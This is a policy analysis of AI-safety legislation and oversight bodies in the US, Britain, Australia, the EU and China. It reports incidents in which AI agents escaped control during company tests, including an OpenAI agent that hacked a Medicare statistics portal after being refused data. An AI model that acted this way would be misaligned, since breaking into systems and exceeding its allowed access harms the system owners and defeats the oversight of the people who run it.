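The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee took up in June, would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. Reports of the bill often mention $100 million a year instead.

Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the bill, offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit of 15 on experts hired under special pay rules, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously.

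The $100 million comes from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader U.S. House discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft authorizes that amount for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029. It would also let CAISI charge fees to large AI developers and to the private auditors it licenses, and spend the money without a new vote each year. The consumer bureau is similarly protected from yearly appropriations, and Congress kept that protection when it lowered the bureau's cap in 2025. But both CAISI proposals would expire, the draft's after three years and the bill's after five.

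Obernolte argued for more money at a July hearing, citing the attack on Hugging Face. Congress had not enacted any increase by early December.

### Which agency each bill puts in charge

The bills disagree about who should hold the power as much as about how strong it should be.

| Proposal | Who decides | Main power | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, on CAISI | Commerce's testing centre | Voluntary tests | Approved in committee |
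| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders to stop or restrict a model | In two committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce rules | Compulsory review before release | In two committees |
| Chip-export clauses | Mainly Commerce, which licenses exports | Tighter limits on sales to China | Proposed for the defence authorization act |

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI some of what it lacked in June 2026. CAISI's director "shall be included in any interagency process" on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The director could also publish evaluations, but would need a company's consent to include information it had provided. The bill gives CAISI no regulatory power, and no government could use what a company tells CAISI to regulate that company. This protection may make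 developers more candid, as a similar one does for pilots who report mistakes to NASA, but it would also keep useful evidence from the FTC.

The FRONTIER Act goes much further. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but they had published many of its ideas in June. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is close to the power the government lacked in the summer, when the dangerous agents were running inside a company's own tests. However, the secretary is a political appointee who used export controls against Anthropic in June.

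Earlier in the drafting, Obernolte and Trahan defined a catastrophic risk as the risk that certain kinds of model behaviour would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Their June draft excluded risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Such a rule could restrain private developers without restricting lawful military use, so Congress could strengthen safety rules and speed up military AI in the same year.

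Trahan's rewrite has cost the bill some of its bipartisan support. According to Lau and colleagues, it would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The original bill would have stopped states from adding certain duties for developers, but Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. This difference matters more now that Democrats have won a majority of governorships.

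The American AI Security Act, the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, would have Commerce write the rules in coordination with the Pentagon and the NSA. The NSA would examine whether each covered model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a dangerous model could be released if the NSA had too few reviewers to keep up. Congress removed a similar default from American drug law in 1962.

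Other proposals would involve more agencies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, and one by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new safety agency. Members do not always favour the agencies their own committees oversee. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee from January, wants NIST to lead a process for testing models.

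### The clauses that may pass first

The proposals most likely to pass quickly concern chip exports, not runaway agents. In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed the board to take him back. According to Lau and colleagues, the episode strengthened an existing effort to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported including some limits.

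One of the measures, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced AI chips to China or giving it remote access to them. The Commerce Department's export bureau would probably do most of the enforcement. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the bureau, more than forty times CAISI's budget. Although the bureau restricts technology, these limits would restrain China's AI development and might strengthen the American military's lead.

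The chip clauses had an advantage over the CAISI bill because their supporters had bills ready, a foreign rival to blame and a must-pass bill close to a vote. The summer's incidents offered a clearer reason to test American models, but Congress passed no must-pass bill containing a testing law in the following months.

### A new majority and its committees

Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues gave them at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Those majorities let Democrats set the agenda but not make law alone, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

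In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. The poll question combined two separate issues, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on testing models for dangerous abilities. The poll is good evidence that AI mattered in the election, but it does not show that voters wanted a stronger safety institute.

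House Republicans still hoped to pass Obernolte's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. After that, Democrats will have the most influence over the yearly spending bills, which Trump needs as much as they do. They could use those bills to add tens of millions of dollars for CAISSI without passing a separate AI law. They can also issue subpoenas without the president's signature. In late November, Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work, Defense Daily reported. This may slow inquiries into AI companies with federal contracts.

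The new majority has not agreed on who will handle AI. Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept the Democratic leadership on 1 December by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not taken a position on that proposal.

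The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the Gottheimer bill went to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence. The chairs of these three committees could lose their most prominent hearings to a select panel. Existing committees also know their agencies well, and a new panel would need time to learn. But when several committees must agree, each can delay a bill that gives power to an agency it does not oversee. The defence bill usually has an easier path because the armed services committees manage it and add other members' proposals as they go.

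After Sputnik, the Senate created a special committee on space in February 1958, and the House followed in March. The House committee soon became permanent, so the new space agency had legislators whose own standing depended partly on its success. That committee's direct descendant is today's House Science Committee, which approved the CAISI bill.

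## The same shocks in Britain, Australia, the European Union and China

By early December 2026, Congress had given the American testing centre no new money or powers in response to the year's AI events. Other governments faced the same models and runaway agents but had different institutions, so their choices help show how much of the American outcome came from the events themselves.

### Britain: more money, no new powers

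Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023, the same year as the American centre, but grew much larger. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has a budget of about £66 million a year (roughly $86 million at $1.30 to the pound), according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a press release from campaigners, gave the same yearly figure in November, so the institute had this budget before any of the 2026 events.

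Estimates of the British institute's budget range from almost six to about eight times that of the American centre, because writers count the American budget differently. The Associated Press used the yearly appropriation of $10 million and got a ratio of about eight. In July, Transformer added half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of $15 million, and got almost six. Both ratios are reasonable, and neither includes the extra money Britain announced in October.

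The institute also had better access to models than other European authorities. In May it was the only one that had tested Claude Mythos Preview directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI.

The institute has close ties to GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends networks. Britain brought intelligence expertise into its testing office, while the White House gave the central ruling to the NSA. The British arrangement could still tilt the institute towards risks that interest intelligence agencies, such as hacking,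 and away from others.

In late October the Chancellor, John Healey, announced more money for AI security, totalling more than £415 million according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

| Recipient | New money |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre at the National Cyber Security Centre for finding exposed systems | £70 million |
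| First phase of a "Cyber Shield" of AI agents for network defence | £60 million |

If the institute spends its £120 million over three years, its yearly budget will rise by about 60 per cent. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the package probably had other origins, since techUK had already asked for more funding for the institute. The clearest response to those incidents is a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to cases involving rogue agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026).

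The same Budget gave the Army £400 million for drones, more than three times the institute's increase. The AI incidents probably explain little of the drone money. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 had already promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons, mainly because of the war in Ukraine.

The institute had no regulatory powers in July, and the Budget added only money, so developers can still refuse its tests. The government also depends on two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, for its new biosecurity work. According to techUK, the companies are to provide up to £200 million in credits and model access. Ministers who accept this help may hesitate to make the companies' cooperation compulsory.

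### Australia: a breach and a promised regulator

Australia had much less in place. In December 2025 ministers shelved plans for ten mandatory guardrails on AI, as Johnson reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025). They had announced an AI Safety Institute a week earlier. By July 2026 they had partly changed course. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* promised national standards for AI, to be coordinated by a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department. The government also declared AI a "critical and urgent innovation priority" for defence and national security, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

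Ministers did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, the agent hacked a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

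OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, the body responsible for understanding such systems.

Australia's parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August. At its hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI would welcome compulsory reporting. Six days later the committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seeking both stronger safety oversight and a larger role for the security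 agencies. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the letter asked the government to place independent experts inside the leading companies and to let companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them.

On 10 November the Australian government promised a new regulator with "significant penalties". To operate in Australia, companies would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards. They would also have to report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

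Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by government agencies. One is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. This would help prosecutors in cases like the imagined water shutdown. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press story, reported that it was still unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law.

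The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence agency, may also gain. At the start of October the government wanted companies to report rogue agents to both the affected organization and the directorate, according to *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), a digest by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. In November ministers spoke more generally of notifying the government. As with the American reporting system, who receives the reports could affect how candid companies are. The committee had recommended wider limits on using reported information in enforcement, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's announcement did not mention them.

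None of this was law by early December. The November announcement came without a draft bill and left open which companies the rules would cover. In September experts had called for more money and staff for the AI Safety Institute, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026), but the government does not seem to have announced any by early December. Labor had hoped to introduce legislation in 2026, but by December Information Age expected it in 2027. The government has also kept the full review secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The published recommendations may therefore not show everything the security agencies gained.

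Australia was already returning to regulation when it issued the July standards, before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach. The breach probably made the plan tougher, since between July and November the government added a dedicated regulator and possible criminal penalties.

### The European Union: a regulator already on its way

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The timing was a coincidence, since the AI Act had set the date in 2024. The office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also reported that legislators had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated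 products, August 2028.

Before it gained legal powers in August, the Commission had to rely on the companies' goodwill. By May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still had no access to the model, The Decoder reported. The British institute had access, though it had no legal powers.

The office began using its powers in late August, when it sent its first formal requests for information. It asked companies how they secured their models, how outside experts evaluated the models and how the companies monitored them after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that these requests are legally binding, and that the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

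In the autumn, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have missed, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice the Medicare breach.

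On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information. The companies could face fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. They may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research activity and the agents escaped during internal tests, but Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of that research.

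Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A system sold for both civilian and military use stays within the Act, at least for its civilian use. The AI Office could therefore fine a company over a commercial model but could not stop a European army from deploying an unsafe targeting system, since that decision belongs to national governments.

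European governments were already increasing military AI spending before Mythos. In May 2025, a year earlier, they agreed on SAFE, a €150 billion loan scheme for buying weapons that also covers AI. Their reasons were Russia and doubts about American protection. A stronger AI Office does not slow that spending, which has its own laws, budgets and officials.

### China: compulsory rules and a closed military budget

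Before 2026, China had more mandatory controls on civilian AI than the United States. Since 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required security assessments of generative AI services that could influence public opinion. In February 2025 Chinese research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to work with foreign safety institutes. The association is a network of existing organizations with no regulatory power.

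Chinese law also gives the intelligence services a way to benefit from AI that finds software flaws. Since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the ministry shares this information with bodies including the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. If Chinese companies used a model like Mythos to check their own software, the industry ministry might learn of far more flaws without new powers.

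Two measures from September 2026 show Chinese officials protecting and supplying the AI industry. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), drawing on other news reports, says that China extended its travel restrictions on important AI and chip staff, so that spouses and children of certain executives now also need approval to go abroad. The industry ministry also asked companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance how many of one type of Nvidia chip they wanted to buy, and officials told some of them that Beijing intended to approve purchases. Neither measure is clearly a response to Mythos or to the runaway agents, so both are weak evidence about which Chinese bodies gained from the events of 2026.

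The military side is harder still to judge because China publishes a total for defence spending, about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, but no figure for AI. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military estimated that actual spending was 40 to 90 per cent higher than the announced budget. In 2024 the army split up the force that had handled cyber, space and information warfare, and it publishes no budgets for the forces that replaced it. A large increase in military AI after Mythos could therefore go unnoticed abroad.

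### How much four cases can show

If an institution's standing before a shock predicted what restraint would gain from it, Australia should have promised the least.

| | Position before the events | Restraint by early December 2026 | Defence and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Well-funded institute without legal powers | £120 million more for the institute | £70 million centre at part of GCHQ; £400 million for Army drones |
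| Australia | New institute, shelved guardrails | Regulator and compulsory duties promised | Early access to models recommended; possible role receiving reports |
| European Union | Regulator with powers due in August | Powers in use, formal proceedings planned | Outside the AI Act |
| China | Compulsory assessment of some services | No gain clearly due to the events | Spending on AI not disclosed |

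Standing predicts the British result fairly well, since the institute already had staff and access to models and could absorb more money. But Australia, which had one of the weakest institutions, promised the strongest new powers, probably because an AI agent had broken into its government's systems. The European Union's powers did not come from the shock, but its regulator could send binding questions within weeks, which supports the narrower claim that an existing regulator can act sooner.

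Governments may also be more reluctant to regulate domestic companies, an explanation that fits about as well. The American government was dealing with companies it regards as national champions in a race with China. For Australia and the European Union, the companies were foreign, so most of the cost of new rules would fall elsewhere. Britain is a less clear case, since Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. Differences between the political parties in power could matter too, and four cases are too few to separate these explanations.

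These governments also influence each other. Ministers in all these places read about the same incidents, and in September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of the most advanced models. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among governments that decided separately.

Even so, these few cases show that an AI shock does not have to move testing into an intelligence agency. In Britain the civilian testers kept their role after Mythos, and Australia plans to give its testers a larger one. Canada, Japan and South Korea would make a better test of whether an institute's standing matters. All three have safety institutes and depend largely on American models, so researchers could compare each institute's strength in early 2026 with what it had gained a year later.
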